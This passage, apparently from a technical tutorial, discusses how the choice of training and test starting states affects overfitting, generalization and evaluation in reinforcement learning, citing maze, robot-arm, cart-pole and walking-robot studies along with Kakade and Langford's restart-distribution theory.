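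To see how much the agents could memorize, the study flipped the sign of each object's reward with 50% probability in the training mazes. An object's appearance then did not indicate whether it was worth collecting, so the agents had to remember each maze separately. After training on 1,000 such mazes, the agents still earned about 2.0 in training and slightly less than zero on new mazes.

The study then added randomness by starting the agent at a random position in the maze and by using sticky actions at the 25% rate from the Atari work. Training with this randomness improved results on new mazes only a little, and agents could still learn mazes with random rewards almost perfectly. Adding the randomness only at test time did not reveal poor generalization either. Agents trained without it still scored well in their training mazes with random positions, sticky actions or both. An agent trained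 on 10 mazes and one trained on 10,000 scored nearly the same under sticky actions, although their scores on new mazes differed widely.

The Brute failed under sticky actions because it replays a stored list of actions, and one mistimed action can make the rest of the list useless. A neural network chooses each action based on its current observation. If a sticky action moves the agent one square too far, the network receives a slightly different image of a maze it was trained on and can usually correct the error. The overfitted agents had memorized the mazes, and neither kind of randomness changed those.

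A random start can therefore reveal only a dependence on the parts of the starting state that it randomizes. In these experiments, random placement changed the agent's position but not the walls or the objects, which were also part of the initial state. Similarly, if a test of the robot arm that puts cups on a shelf places the cup at random points on the table but always uses the cup from training, it reveals little about how the arm will handle a different cup. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate training and test sets even when the environment is already noisy.

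### Agents that walked into lava

A low score on unfamiliar starts may mean that the agent ran out of time or that it did something dangerous. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* counted these two failures separately. Its agents moved around a 5-by-5 grid with one goal square and one lava square. Reaching the goal ended the episode with a reward of 1, touching the lava ended it with a reward of −1, and running out of time after 50 steps gave a reward of 0. The study treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching the lava as a catastrophe.

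DQN agents trained on 1,000 layouts still walked into lava on some new layouts, although they had had many chances in training to learn that it was bad. An ordinary test on held-out starts exposed this danger, which an evaluator looking only at training performance would have missed. The study found that agents could perform perfectly on the training layouts and still fail dangerously on new ones.

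Averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced the number of catastrophes in the grid. So did adding a trained classifier that blocked actions it predicted would lead straight into lava. However, with more than 100 training layouts, agents that used the classifier solved fewer new layouts than plain DQN agents did. A possible explanation given in the study is that the classifier was also blocking safe actions.

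Averaging helped much less in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. The study trained groups of five PPO agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, and letting the five decide together was not much safer than using one. In the grid, the fatal move comes one step before the lava, but a CoinRun agent has to recognize the danger earlier because it jumps several steps before it lands and cannot change course in the air.

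The five agents' value estimates were still useful as a warning. When the agents had trained on only 10 levels, accounting for disagreement among the estimates made it easier to predict a fall one step ahead, in time to call for human help where it is available. The advantage shrank for predictions further ahead and for agents trained on more levels.

### Fine-tuned agents in other rooms

Many agents now learn a policy by imitation and then improve it with reinforcement learning. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agents follow written instructions such as "go to the red ball" in small simulated buildings. The study trained a network on expert demonstrations, fine-tuned it with several algorithms on 50 fixed combinations of building and instruction, and measured success on the same 50. It then measured success again after moving the agents to random positions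 in other rooms, as described earlier.

The table gives success rates in per cent, first from the original starting states and then from the moved ones. REINFORCE is an older and simpler policy gradient method than PPO, and Poly-PPO is the study's own method.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | PPO | REINFORCE | Poly-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2 → 30.2 | 46.2 → 21.1 | 73.0 → 41.3 | 80.2 → 60.6 |
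| Pickup | 21.4 → 15.2 | 33.4 → 12.5 | 39.8 → 22.0 | 63.2 → 33.4 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 → 20.0 | 32.2 → 16.6 | 45.4 → 19.3 | 47.0 → 30.6 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 → 23.8 | 38.8 → 26.6 | 33.4 → 22.5 | 45.2 → 34.3 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 → 65.0 | 89.2 → 15.3 | 89.6 → 82.7 | 92.4 → 88.7 |

In Four Rooms, the gap between PPO and REINFORCE was 0.4 percentage points with the original starts and 67 points with the moved ones. The ordinary score would have given an engineer almost no basis for choosing between them. With the original starts, PPO also appeared to have improved the original policy by almost 19 points. With the moved starts, it did 50 points worse than that policy, and it did worse than the original policy in four of the five tasks. The walker experiment could not show this reversal in ranking.

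Moving the starts never lowered the success rate of the policy before fine-tuning by more than about six points, so PPO's collapse in Four Rooms probably did not happen because the new positions were much harder in themselves. But the comparison somewhat favors the earlier policy, because the study chose the new positions from rooms that policy had visited. The results might have been different for rooms it never reached.

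The study's explanation is that fine-tuning can make a policy lose most of its earlier routes and keep a few that reliably earn reward. Those routes are enough as long as every episode starts where training did. Poly-PPO is designed to prevent this loss by scoring groups of attempts together. It multiplies their average reward by a measure of how different they are, so four successful trips through the same rooms score lower than four through different rooms.

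Poly-PPO had the highest success rate of the four from the moved starts in every task, although it still lost almost 30 points on Pickup. The experiment does not show how much of this came from the new objective, because Poly-PPO also returns to states partway through an episode and begins extra attempts there, which gives it more starting points than ordinary PPO. REINFORCE lost only seven points in Four Rooms without these extra starts. PPO and REINFORCE trained from the same 50 starting configurations, so the training starts alone cannot explain why PPO's success rate collapsed and REINFORCE's did not. The learning algorithm also matters, and a policy's score from the original starts does not show whether it will still succeed from moved ones.

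### What decides the size of the drop

The losses in these experiments range from nothing to almost the entire score, partly for physical reasons. HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, did about as well from the widest range of starting states whether it had trained on that range or from a single pose. *Learning to Locomote* suggests that HalfCheetah and Ant are so stable on the ground that they soon settle into similar positions wherever they begin. If many starts lead to the same few states within a second, a policy that handles those states can handle nearly all the starts. Walker2D has to balance on two legs, so it doesn't settle in this way.

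Stability does not fully explain the results, though. Ant policies learned almost as well from wide starts as from narrow ones, as the explanation predicts. But when tested from the widest starts, the Ant policy trained from one pose scored only about half as much as the policy trained from those starts. A stable body may make it easy to learn from varied starts, but a policy may still need to train on them to perform well from them.

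The number of training starts needed depends heavily on the task. About ten seeds were enough for Acrobot, a two-part pendulum with a motor at the middle joint, and about five were enough for Thrower. When Zhang and colleagues gave Thrower five boxes and told the agent which one to hit, a clear gap remained even with 100 seeds. The mazes needed between 1,000 and 10,000 seeds.

Whether an agent overfits can depend on what it observes, even when the task stays the same. On cart-pole, Zhang and colleagues found no sign of overfitting when the agent received the four state variables, but clear overfitting when it received images of the screen. They also built a task from photographs and handwritten digits, in which the agent uncovers an image piece by piece and then classifies it. With handwritten digits, a gap between training and test performance remained after training on 10,000 images. Real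 images contain many more accidental details that an agent can memorize than simple simulations do, so a number of training seeds that is sufficient in simulation may be far too small for a robot with a camera.

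## Choosing the states to learn from

In the walking and throwing experiments, agents trained from more varied starting states usually did better from new ones. Engineers can therefore have good reason to train agents from states where the task would rarely begin. The training starts determine what the agent practises, and they need not match the test starts, which determine how much each situation counts in the score. For example, if 5% of the cups a robot arm will handle are lying down, the arm may need to spend far more than 5% of its practice on those cups.

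### Restarts and small updates

Kakade and Langford make this idea precise. The task draws its starting states from a distribution D, but the engineer can also start the agent in states drawn from a second distribution, μ, which they call a *restart distribution*. The engineer doesn't need a full model of the physics to do this, but must be able to put the agent in a state and let it act from there. That isn't possible when the agent learns from one continuous run and can never go back.

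The aim is still a high score from D. A more even μ gives the agent experience of states it would rarely reach from D, so improvements in those states count for more during training.

Kakade and Langford's algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*, changes the policy in many small steps. It uses the *advantage* of each action. This is the expected return from taking the action once and then following the current policy, minus the expected return from following the current policy throughout. The *policy advantage* of a candidate policy is the average advantage of its actions over the states the current policy visits when episodes start from μ. Kakade and Langford multiply all returns by 1 − γ, so a score lies between 0 and R, the largest possible one-step reward.

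For a chosen tolerance ε, the algorithm works as follows:

1. A learning method proposes a candidate whose policy advantage is within ε of the best possible.
2. The algorithm runs episodes from μ to estimate that policy advantage to within ε/3.
3. If the estimate is below 2ε/3, the algorithm stops and returns the current policy.
4. Otherwise, it mixes a little of the candidate into the current policy and goes back to step 1.

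At each time step, the mixed policy follows the candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise, where

α = (1 − γ) × (estimate − ε/3) / 4R

With γ = 0.99, R = 1, ε = 0.1 and an estimate of 0.2, α is about 0.0004. The steps are this small because a candidate that is better on average may still choose worse actions in some states. An agent that switched to it completely might visit those states more often and score lower than before.

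With high probability, every update raises the score from μ by at least ε²/(72R). The score cannot exceed R, so the algorithm needs at most 72R²/ε² candidates, or 7,200 with these numbers. When it stops, no other policy has a policy advantage of 2ε or more over the one it returns.

### The mismatch coefficient

The choice of μ does not change the limit of 7,200 candidates, but it can strongly affect how well the final policy does from D. Write π for the policy that the algorithm returns and π* for an optimal policy. Kakade and Langford's bound, combined with their stopping rule, gives

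J(π*, D) − J(π, D) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)² × maxₛ [ d*(s) / μ(s) ]

Here d*(s) is the share of discounted time that the optimal policy spends in state s when episodes start from D. The last factor is the *mismatch coefficient*, the largest ratio of how often an optimal policy visits a state to how often training starts there. Agarwal and colleagues use the same ratio to describe how hard a task is to explore.

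Suppose an optimal policy spends 10% of its time in a state where only 0.1% of training episodes begin. The ratio is 0.10 / 0.001 = 100. If no other state has a higher ratio, the coefficient is 100, and the guarantee is 100 times weaker than with the lowest possible coefficient, 1. Starting 1% of training episodes in that state would reduce its ratio to 10. The coefficient equals 1 only if training starts in each state as often as the optimal policy visits it. Kakade and Langford suggest using any prior knowledge of which states the optimal policy visits to choose the training start distribution μ.

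The ratio appears in the bound because the policy advantage is an average, and rarely visited states contribute little to it. The algorithm may therefore stop without learning a much better action in such a state, even if an optimal policy spends 10% of its time there. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) converts an average advantage into a difference in score. The other arises because starting an episode in a state guarantees only one step there, and that step makes up 1 − γ of the discounted time.

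*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that such a ratio is finite only if the training distribution gives some probability to every state that matters. With uniform starts, the ratio is at most the number of states. This bound is useful for a small maze but not for chess, which has about 10⁴⁵ board layouts according to *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (2026).

### What the bound leaves open

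The actual loss may be far smaller than this upper bound. With γ = 0.99 and a coefficient of 100, the bound is two million times ε. No policy can lose more than 1 when R = 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0000005. At that tolerance, the limit on the number of candidates is about 3 × 10¹⁴.

Training can succeed even when the coefficient is infinite. An agent that starts every episode in the same state has an infinite coefficient unless the optimal policy never leaves that state. Yet the simulated walker that trained from a single pose walked well from that pose, because it reached the other states it needed by walking. Kakade and Langford also give a tighter bound that replaces μ(s) with the share of time the learned policy spends in s, but an engineer cannot know that share before training. The engineer also cannot rely on random actions to make it large enough. *Policy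 Gradient with Tree Search* (2025) points out that even when the agent sometimes acts at random, the mismatch between the states an optimal policy visits and those the agent visits can grow exponentially with the number of states.

A lower coefficient also does not show that one set of training starts will work better than another. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about fixed-length tasks, where training episodes can begin at different time steps. Spreading the starts evenly over the time steps protects against the worst case but may not give the smallest mismatch in a particular task.

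The coefficient also leaves out states that an optimal policy never visits. If D contains only upright cups and an optimal arm never knocks one over, fallen cups don't affect the coefficient, and an arm that cannot pick up a fallen cup can still meet the bound. Kakade and Langford prove their result for any test distribution, so an engineer who cares about fallen cups can include them in D.

Some of the theory does not carry over to other kinds of reinforcement learning. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) explains that when the score is the undiscounted long-run average reward, starting from a broad range of states no longer keeps the mismatch finite, because the long-run distribution of states does not depend on where the agent began. *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* gives counterexamples showing that a classic method that learns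 from complete returns may not converge to an optimal policy, even if episodes can begin with any combination of state and first action. The paper's remedy is to adjust the learning rates for how often each first action is chosen in a given starting state.

### Five sources of training starts

| Training starts | What the engineer needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own starts | Nothing extra | Little practice in states that the agent rarely reaches |
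| Uniform over valid states | A way to generate valid states and reset to any of them | Many starts may be too far from any reward |
| States from demonstrations | Recordings of the task being done well | Practice stays near the demonstrated routes |
| The agent's own past states | A simulator that can return to saved states | No starts in places the agent has never reached |
| Reverse curriculum | One state with the task complete, resets to any state, and actions that can be undone | Starts spread in every direction from the goal, including away from the test starts |

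The task's own starting states are a reasonable first choice if the agent can already reach the target region from them. They also make the training score easy to interpret. The other choices are mainly useful when the agent finds too little reward or practises too few of the states it needs.

Uniform starts give the best protection against leaving a state out, but they can work badly when the only reward comes at the goal. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated seven-joint arm to place a ring on a tight-fitting peg and to insert and turn a key. Each task's own starts were approximately uniform over feasible positions within 40 centimetres of the goal. Agents trained from these starts succeeded in about 10% of ring tests and 2% of key tests.

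These successes came only from starts very close to the goal, such as those with the ring already on the peg. The ring was already on the peg in 5,660 of the 39,530 states in the ring test set, or about 14%. The agent could therefore reach a 10% success rate without ever putting the ring on the peg.

An agent that receives too few rewards can also learn a poor policy. In a maze, some of the uniformly trained policies reached the goal from one side only. Florensa and colleagues explain that the few early successes may all have come from that side, so the agent learned to move in the same direction everywhere.

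### Growing the starts outwards from the goal

Florensa and colleagues' alternative trains the agent on the end of the task first. Their method, *reverse curriculum generation*, begins with a single state in which the task is complete and then repeats these steps:

1. Put the arm in one of the current starting states and take 50 random actions, saving every state along the way. Repeat from other starting states, including the newly saved ones, until there are 10,000 states, and pick 200 of them.
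2. Add 100 useful starting states from earlier rounds, so the agent does not forget what it learned there.
3. Train the policy from these starts.
4. Keep the starts from which the agent succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and use them for the next round.

Starts from which the agent succeeds less than 10% of the time provide too little reward to learn from, and the agent has already mastered those from which it succeeds more than 90% of the time. The method finds new starts by taking random actions, because every state the arm reaches by acting is physically possible, while small random changes to the joint angles could put the arm inside another object.

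Agents trained this way succeeded from a wide range of distant starts in both the ring and key tasks. When the researchers skipped step 4 and kept all the starts, learning was slower but still better than with uniform starts. In the maze, sampling positions from the whole space and keeping only those of suitable difficulty worked even better, but it needed orders of magnitude more experience.

The method assumes that random actions can lead from the goal to the required starts and back. This is plausible for placing a ring on a peg, but not for cracking an egg. The method also doesn't steer its expansion towards the test starts. Florensa and colleagues suggest doing so when those starts are far from the goal and the engineer knows roughly where they are.

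### Starting from the agent's own past

An engineer who has no demonstrations and no list of valid states can save the states the agent visits and restart from those. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) calls this kind of simulator access "local access", since the agent can return only to states it has already seen. According to *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers had proved that local access helps with simple linear models, but knew almost nothing about whether it also helps with large problems that need neural networks.

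*Exploring Restart Distributions* tested the idea with PPO, using restarts from saved states for 10% of the training steps and the task's own starts for the rest. It chose the saved states in one of three ways. The first picked recent states at random, the second favoured states where the agent's value estimate had been most wrong, and the third picked states from the highest-scoring episodes. All scores came from episodes that began at the task's own starts. The first two methods raised scores slightly on HalfCheetah and considerably on Humanoid, a simulated walker with many more joints.

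The third method had its clearest success on a version of Thrower in which the agent received a positive reward only for hitting the goal. With restarts, all 42 runs reached a success rate of just under 50%, while without them the agent learned nothing useful in 80% of runs. But the study included only runs in which the ball hit the goal by luck during the first 50,000 steps, which happened in about 10% of all runs. The result therefore shows that restarts help an agent learn from a rare success, but not whether they help it find the first one.

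Restarting from past states can also improve the policy in states that the usual test never measures. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied this on a small map of four rooms, where they could compare the learned policy's value in every state with the best achievable value. They took the square root of the sum of squared differences, which counts every state equally. They compared uniform starts, restarts from rarely visited states, bonus rewards for rarely tried actions, restarts combined with bonuses, and a standard algorithm with none of these. Under their restart rule, a state visited 10 times was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one visited 1,000 times.

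The exploration methods improved the policy over more of the map, and the improvement was clearest for those that used restarts. Restarts gave results similar to uniform starts, even though they used only states the agent had already reached. But none of the methods came close to the best achievable values. Jordan and colleagues suspect this was partly because they did not shrink the learning updates over time, but they did not test this.

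### Demonstrations and very broad resets

The bound suggests training from the states that an optimal policy visits. Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated gripper that moves a mug to one of four coasters. They trained one agent from the task's usual starting states and another from states that an optimal policy visits, then tested both from the usual starting states. The second agent learned faster and its final performance was nearly 18% better, even though only the first agent was trained and tested from the same distribution.

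Engineers rarely have an optimal policy to sample from, so Sharma and colleagues use states from a few demonstrations. These include states close to the goal, where reward is easy to find, and harder ones near the beginning. How useful the states are depends on how much of the task the demonstrations cover.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstration-based methods with training from a much broader range of starting states on simulated assembly tasks. Its method, OmniReset, begins episodes in four kinds of situation: the gripper away from the object, the gripper close to it, the object already in a stable grasp, and the object near its goal. The object can start anywhere on the table or in the air, and the gripper can approach or hold it at any of 1,000 computed grasp points. The agent learns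 on its own how to get from one situation to another.

The competing methods each received 100 successful demonstrations, and two of them restarted the agent from states along those demonstrations. Yin and colleagues scored every method from starts where the robot had to do the whole task. The competing methods made some progress when the object always began in nearly the same place, but did poorly when it could begin anywhere in an area 300 times as large. They could succeed from near the goal and still fail at the full task, like the uniformly trained agents in Florensa and colleagues' study.

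OmniReset reached high success rates on the full tasks without a curriculum. This is consistent with the earlier failure of uniform starts, because Yin and colleagues also rewarded the agent for moving the gripper towards the object and the object towards the goal. They deliberately included many starts with a good grasp or a nearly finished assembly, and they ran many simulations in parallel. The agent in effect learned the end of the task first and worked backwards, although nobody scheduled the starts in that order.

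### What broader starts cost

Training from a broad range of starting states usually requires more experience, as it did for the walkers in *Learning to Locomote*. When Yin and colleagues ran fewer parallel simulations, the agent still made progress from states near the goal but not on the full task. They suggest that large batches keep the agent from forgetting what it has learned while many of its other starts end in failure.

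More practice in unusual states can also leave less for ordinary ones. Kakade and Langford suggest mixing the two distributions, drawing a share β of training starts from D and the rest from μ. With β = 0.5, the mismatch coefficient at most doubles compared with using μ alone, and half of the episodes still start from the task's own distribution.

On real robots, a person or a scripted routine has to put things back, so the engineer may not be able to choose the starting states at all. *Leave no Trace* (2017) proposes training a second policy to return the robot to its usual initial-state distribution, so the robot can practise without help. Sharma and colleagues also train a second policy, but theirs takes the robot to states like those in the demonstrations. They train a classifier to distinguish demonstrated states from those the second policy reaches, and reward the policy for reaching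 states that the classifier labels as demonstrated.

This method, MEDAL, was tested on three simulated tasks with almost no outside resets. The table gives the final policy's average score over five runs, where 1 is the maximum.

| Where each practice attempt begins | Mug | Door | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starts, reached by a second policy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unfamiliar states, reached by a second policy | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
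| Demonstrated states, reached by a second policy (MEDAL) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Usual starts, with regular outside resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MEDAL was the only method without regular resets that learned to insert the peg, but it did much worse than ordinary training with resets. The robot could push the peg into places where it was hard to retrieve, which left little chance to practise the insertion. On the mug task, all the methods with a second policy scored higher than training with regular resets from the usual starts, although five runs are too few to be confident of the difference.

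Training in simulation avoids the reset problem, but simulation still differs from reality in other ways. Yin and colleagues trained a camera-based policy on 80,000 simulated runs of their agents. The policy inserted a drawer in 84% of simulated tests but only 15% of tests on a real robot. On the peg task, however, its success rate was higher on the real robot than in simulation.

### Training scores no longer measure the task

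When the training starting states differ from the test starting states, the training success rate no longer estimates success at the task. In a reverse curriculum, it can stay near 50% throughout training even as the agent gets much better, because the method replaces the starting states the agent has mastered with harder ones. The agent may succeed half the time at pushing the ring the last centimetre down the peg early in training, and still succeed half the time when it later starts from 40 centimetres away. The generalization gap becomes equally hard to interpret.

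The engineer therefore has to run separate tests throughout training. Every 10,000 training steps, Sharma and colleagues ran ten episodes from the usual starts and kept the results out of the agent's training data. Florensa and colleagues also tested their agents on starts from the original distribution, whatever starts they were training from at the time.

However, a separate set of test starts can come from the same source as the training starts. Florensa and colleagues could not directly sample all the feasible arm positions, so they generated test starts as they did training starts, by taking random actions from the goal, but for much longer. A position that random actions rarely reach would be rare in both sets. They also set every initial velocity to zero, so neither set contained an arm that was already moving.

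## Building a separate test of starting states

To avoid test starts with the same gaps as the training starts, an evaluator can find out how people will use the policy and choose starts to match. The work takes six steps:

1. Write down the target region and where the deployment starts will come from.
2. Divide the target region into named regions.
3. Make three sets of test starts: held-out starts, wider starts that cover the whole target region, and starts concentrated where failure is costly.
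4. Use a reference controller or a planner to remove starts from which no policy can succeed.
5. Split the starts into a validation set for tuning and a final set to use only once.
6. Freeze the starting states or their random seeds, and publish them.

### The six steps for a balancing policy

Suppose a teaching laboratory wants to run a balancing policy on its own cart-pole. The policy trained on starting states from Xu and Tran's range, with each of the four state variables between −0.08 and +0.08. The laboratory and its numbers are made up.

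Step 1 is to find out how episodes will begin. A student may set the pole upright by hand, a swing-up policy may hand over the pole as it nears the top, or someone may bump the cart. The evaluator measures a few dozen starts of each kind and chooses limits that contain almost all of them. In this example, the cart must be within 0.25 metres of the centre and moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The pole must be within 0.35 radians (20 degrees) of upright and turning at no more than 2 radians per second. These limits define the target region, which excludes the hanging pole because the swing-up policy handles it. Writing down the sources of these starts lets a colleague point out a missing one, such as a student who lets go of the pole while still pushing it.

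Step 2 divides the target region into parts that call for different behaviour.

| Region | Which starts belong to it |
|---|---|
| Familiar | All four numbers are within the training range |
| Edge | Any other start with the cart more than 0.15 metres from the centre |
| Falling | Any other start with the pole turning away from upright |
| Returning | All remaining starts |

Each starting state belongs to exactly one region. A falling pole needs a push immediately, while a returning pole may need only gentle braking. The cart has little room to move near the edge.

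Step 3 is to draw the starts. One uniform draw over the whole target region would not be enough, because only about one start in 2,100 would lie within the training range on all four numbers. The evaluator therefore makes three sets:

- The held-out set, drawn from the training range, shows whether the policy can do what it practised.
- The wider set contains equal numbers of starts from the four regions. It shows where the policy is weak.
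- The costly set contains edge starts in which the pole is falling towards the nearer end of the track. The cart has to drive towards the end stop to catch the pole, and a collision could damage it. If such starts make up 1% of use, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten.

How many starts each set needs depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect.

Step 4 deals with starts from which no policy can balance the pole. Suppose the motor can accelerate the cart at up to 3 metres per second squared. A pole that starts at rest, tilted by an angle θ, can come back up only if 3 cos θ is greater than 9.81 sin θ, which means a tilt of less than about 17 degrees. The target region extends to 20 degrees, so it includes some starts that no policy can save.

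For a pole that is already moving, the evaluator can run a planner, a program that uses a model of the cart to search for a sequence of voltages that keeps the pole up. Finding one shows that the start is possible, at least in the model. A start may still be possible when the planner finds none, because a longer search might find one. Unless physics rules these starts out, the evaluator should list them separately and report how many there are in each region. The evaluator should not drop every start from which the tested policies fail, because that would remove the failures the test is supposed to find.

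Starting states from which no policy can save the pole still matter to the laboratory. If one bump in twenty leaves the pole in such a state, a stronger motor might help with those cases, but a better policy won't.

In step 5, the evaluator puts half of each set aside as the final set. The engineer can use the other half as often as needed to compare networks, adjust the reward and decide when to stop training. If the engineer changes the policy after seeing the final results, the final set becomes another validation set and the evaluator must draw a new one, which takes little work in simulation but a lot on hardware.

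For step 6, storing the four numbers for each start is safer than storing only the seed, because a software update may change the start that a seed produces. The evaluator can also publish the planner's successful runs so that others can check that the starts are possible.

### How designers overfit a test

A designer who sees test results can learn from them even if the agent never trains on the test starts. Whiteson and colleagues give an extreme example from a well-known benchmark, Mountain Car. The best policy for Mountain Car is public knowledge, so a designer could submit a program that follows it from the first step and would beat every competitor that has to learn. More often, a designer tries many settings, keeps those that score well, and gradually fits the program to the test without intending to.

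The effect can be large. Suppose an engineer trains 20 versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 80%, and tests them all on the same 100 starts. If chance alone decides which starts each version fails on, the best version will score about 87% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the policy's success rate by about seven points. In a final test on fresh starts, the same version would score about 80% on average.

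In 2011, Whiteson and colleagues considered this a greater danger in reinforcement learning than policies overfitting their training data. An evaluator can use a simulator to generate fresh data for every test, but a designer can also use it to keep tuning without limit. The later experiments with mazes and throwing arms showed that policies also overfit when the number of training starts is limited.

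Their remedy is to sample whole environments from a distribution. The designer tunes on some samples, and the evaluator tests on others. In the *open* version, the designer knows the distribution and can draw from it freely, but does not know which environments will be in the test. This protects against tuning to particular environments, but the designer can still tune to the distribution, which is a problem if it is a poor match for real use.

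In the *secret* version, the designer receives only a fixed set of tuning environments, and a trusted third party runs the test. That suits a competition, but keeping the distribution secret for years while people compare new methods is probably impractical. Whiteson and colleagues also describe a version that samples the distribution itself before sampling environments from it. For a helicopter, one round of tests might use mostly calm weather and the next mostly strong wind. This accounts for the evaluator's uncertainty about real conditions, but it can require too many trials to be practical.

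Publishing the frozen starts in step 6 involves the same trade-off. Everyone can run an identical test, but later designers can tune to it. A reasonable compromise is to also publish the program that draws the starts, use the frozen set for one comparison, and draw a new final set for the next.

Whiteson and colleagues tried the open version on three small control tasks. The environments they sampled differed in their random disturbances, the scale and form of their observations, and whether episodes began from a fixed or a random state. They compared a learning method that adapts to the range of its observations with one that uses a fixed, very wide range. For each method, they tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 environments and tested the best combination on 100 new environments. The adaptive method did better on all three tasks and roughly matched a method that was given the correct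 range in advance.

They acknowledge that they chose the distribution to favour the adaptive method. The experiment shows that testing on sampled environments can reveal a strength that testing on a single one would hide. It doesn't measure how much designers overfit in practice, or how much the varied starting states contributed to the result.

### When splitting training from testing misleads

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) argue in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the usual separation of training data from test data is misleading in reinforcement learning. In image classification, the data exist before learning begins, but a reinforcement learning agent's policy determines what data it collects. An agent that explores only one corner of a maze can do very well when tested on withheld experience from that corner, even if it cannot cope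 with the rest of the maze.

They therefore classify states by whether the finished policy would encounter them:

| Class | Meaning | Good performance in this class |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | The agent has more than a negligible chance of reaching the state by following its own policy from an ordinary start | Repetition |
| Off-policy | Some other policy would reach the state, but this one almost never does | Interpolation |
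| Unreachable | The state is valid, but no policy reaches it from an ordinary start | Extrapolation |

To perform well on a class of states, an agent must accurately predict its own return from every state in the class, and that return must be close to the best possible. Testing a policy from the starting states used in training measures repetition, which Witty and colleagues consider the weakest kind of generalization.

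They tested agents on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in line segments by moving along them while avoiding five enemies. They built a copy of the game whose board they could edit, and trained a strong version of DQN on it from the ordinary start. They produced off-policy states by letting the agent take over partway through games played by people or other trained agents, or by making it take 10 or 20 random actions. Before play began, they produced unreachable states by removing enemies, moving one enemy along its path, adding a segment, filling in up to four segments, or moving the player.

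In one example, one segment was already filled at the start, which left the agent at least as close to finishing the level, but its reward fell by about a factor of ten. The agent did worst on boards with filled segments and from new player positions, where it mostly stood still and often lost without completing any segment. It also overestimated how well it would do from off-policy and unreachable states, although its estimates were about right in the ordinary game.

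Low scores could mean that the edited boards were just harder. Witty and colleagues checked this by training a new agent on each kind of edit. In four of the five cases, these agents earned between 74% and 94% of the ordinary agent's usual reward, so most of the edits still left plenty of reward available. In the fifth, which removed enemies, the new agent earned only 14%. Removing enemies should make the game easier, so that agent probably learned badly and cannot serve as a reference.

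An agent whose training was varied by taking 50 random actions at the start of every episode scored almost twice as high as the ordinary agent, both from human starts and on all five kinds of edited board. Longer training raised the ordinary score but slightly reduced performance on the edited boards. These results come from one game and one family of agents, so the effects may differ in size on other tasks.

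Unreachable states are useful for testing because they never occur in the ordinary game, so the evaluator can be certain the agent has never seen them, even without access to its training records. By contrast, an agent may have passed through an off-policy state while exploring. Editing the board also changes one thing at a time, whereas a state from a human game differs from the agent's usual states in many ways at once. Witty and colleagues recommend choosing edits that resemble the variation expected in use.

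Splitting the starts by region answers part of their objection. If no training episode begins with the cart near the edge, a test that starts there measures more than performance within the starting range the engineer chose for training. But an agent may still drive the cart to the edge during training, and some agents may do so far more often than others, so a test start that is new to one policy can be familiar to another. An evaluator with access to the training records can count how often each policy visited each region and report the counts beside the scores. Those records may not be available for a policy from an outside supplier.

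### Taking over from another agent

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* applies the handover idea to simulated walking robots. A "stranger" agent runs first, and the agent under test takes over partway through. The stranger did well when it continued from the same states, which is evidence that doing well from them is possible. In the study, a state counts as controllable if a high-scoring run passes through it with enough time left for the test.

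The study trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four bodies and four algorithms. Each agent made 200 runs. The study kept the 100 runs with the highest returns and took five states from each. Another agent then started from each state and passed if it stayed up for the required number of steps. The study left out HalfCheetah because its simulator does not end the episode when the robot falls over.

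The table gives failure rates in per cent for two of the algorithms, PPO and SAC. SAC is another standard method, and it encourages varied actions. The strangers used the same algorithm as the agents that took over, and only their random seeds differed.

| Body | SAC strangers continuing | SAC agents taking over | PPO strangers continuing | PPO agents taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.92 | 38.0 | 3.91 | 81.6 |
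| Walker2d | 0.78 | 26.9 | 0.00 | 70.1 |
| Hopper | 0.37 | 32.6 | 0.85 | 56.5 |
| Ant | 0.63 | 2.70 | 1.03 | 3.52 |

The agents taking over failed far more often than the strangers did from the same states, except on the stable, four-legged Ant. Results also varied widely between pairs of agents, with a standard deviation of 34 points for SAC on Humanoid.

The study found that each agent holds the robot's upper body in its own fixed posture. An agent that takes over has to change the inherited posture to its own without losing balance, which it has never practised. A plot of the states visited by six Humanoid agents showed almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm.

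The training remedy, *Self-Trajectory Augmentation*, starts about 90% of training episodes from states the agent visited earlier in training. It keeps only states that were followed by high rewards over the next 50 steps. For each of these episodes, it draws five candidates and chooses the one with the lowest current value estimate. The agent then acts for up to 100 steps. Training took three million steps, the same number as for ordinary SAC.

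On Humanoid, the failure rate after taking over from other SAC agents fell from 38.0% to 5.8%, and on Walker2d it fell from 26.9% to 7.3%. Performance from the ordinary starts did not get worse. Another method started training episodes from the states of separately trained agents. With 16 such agents, failures on Humanoid fell to 13.2%, but this required much more training. With only one, they rose to 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to the other agent's runs.

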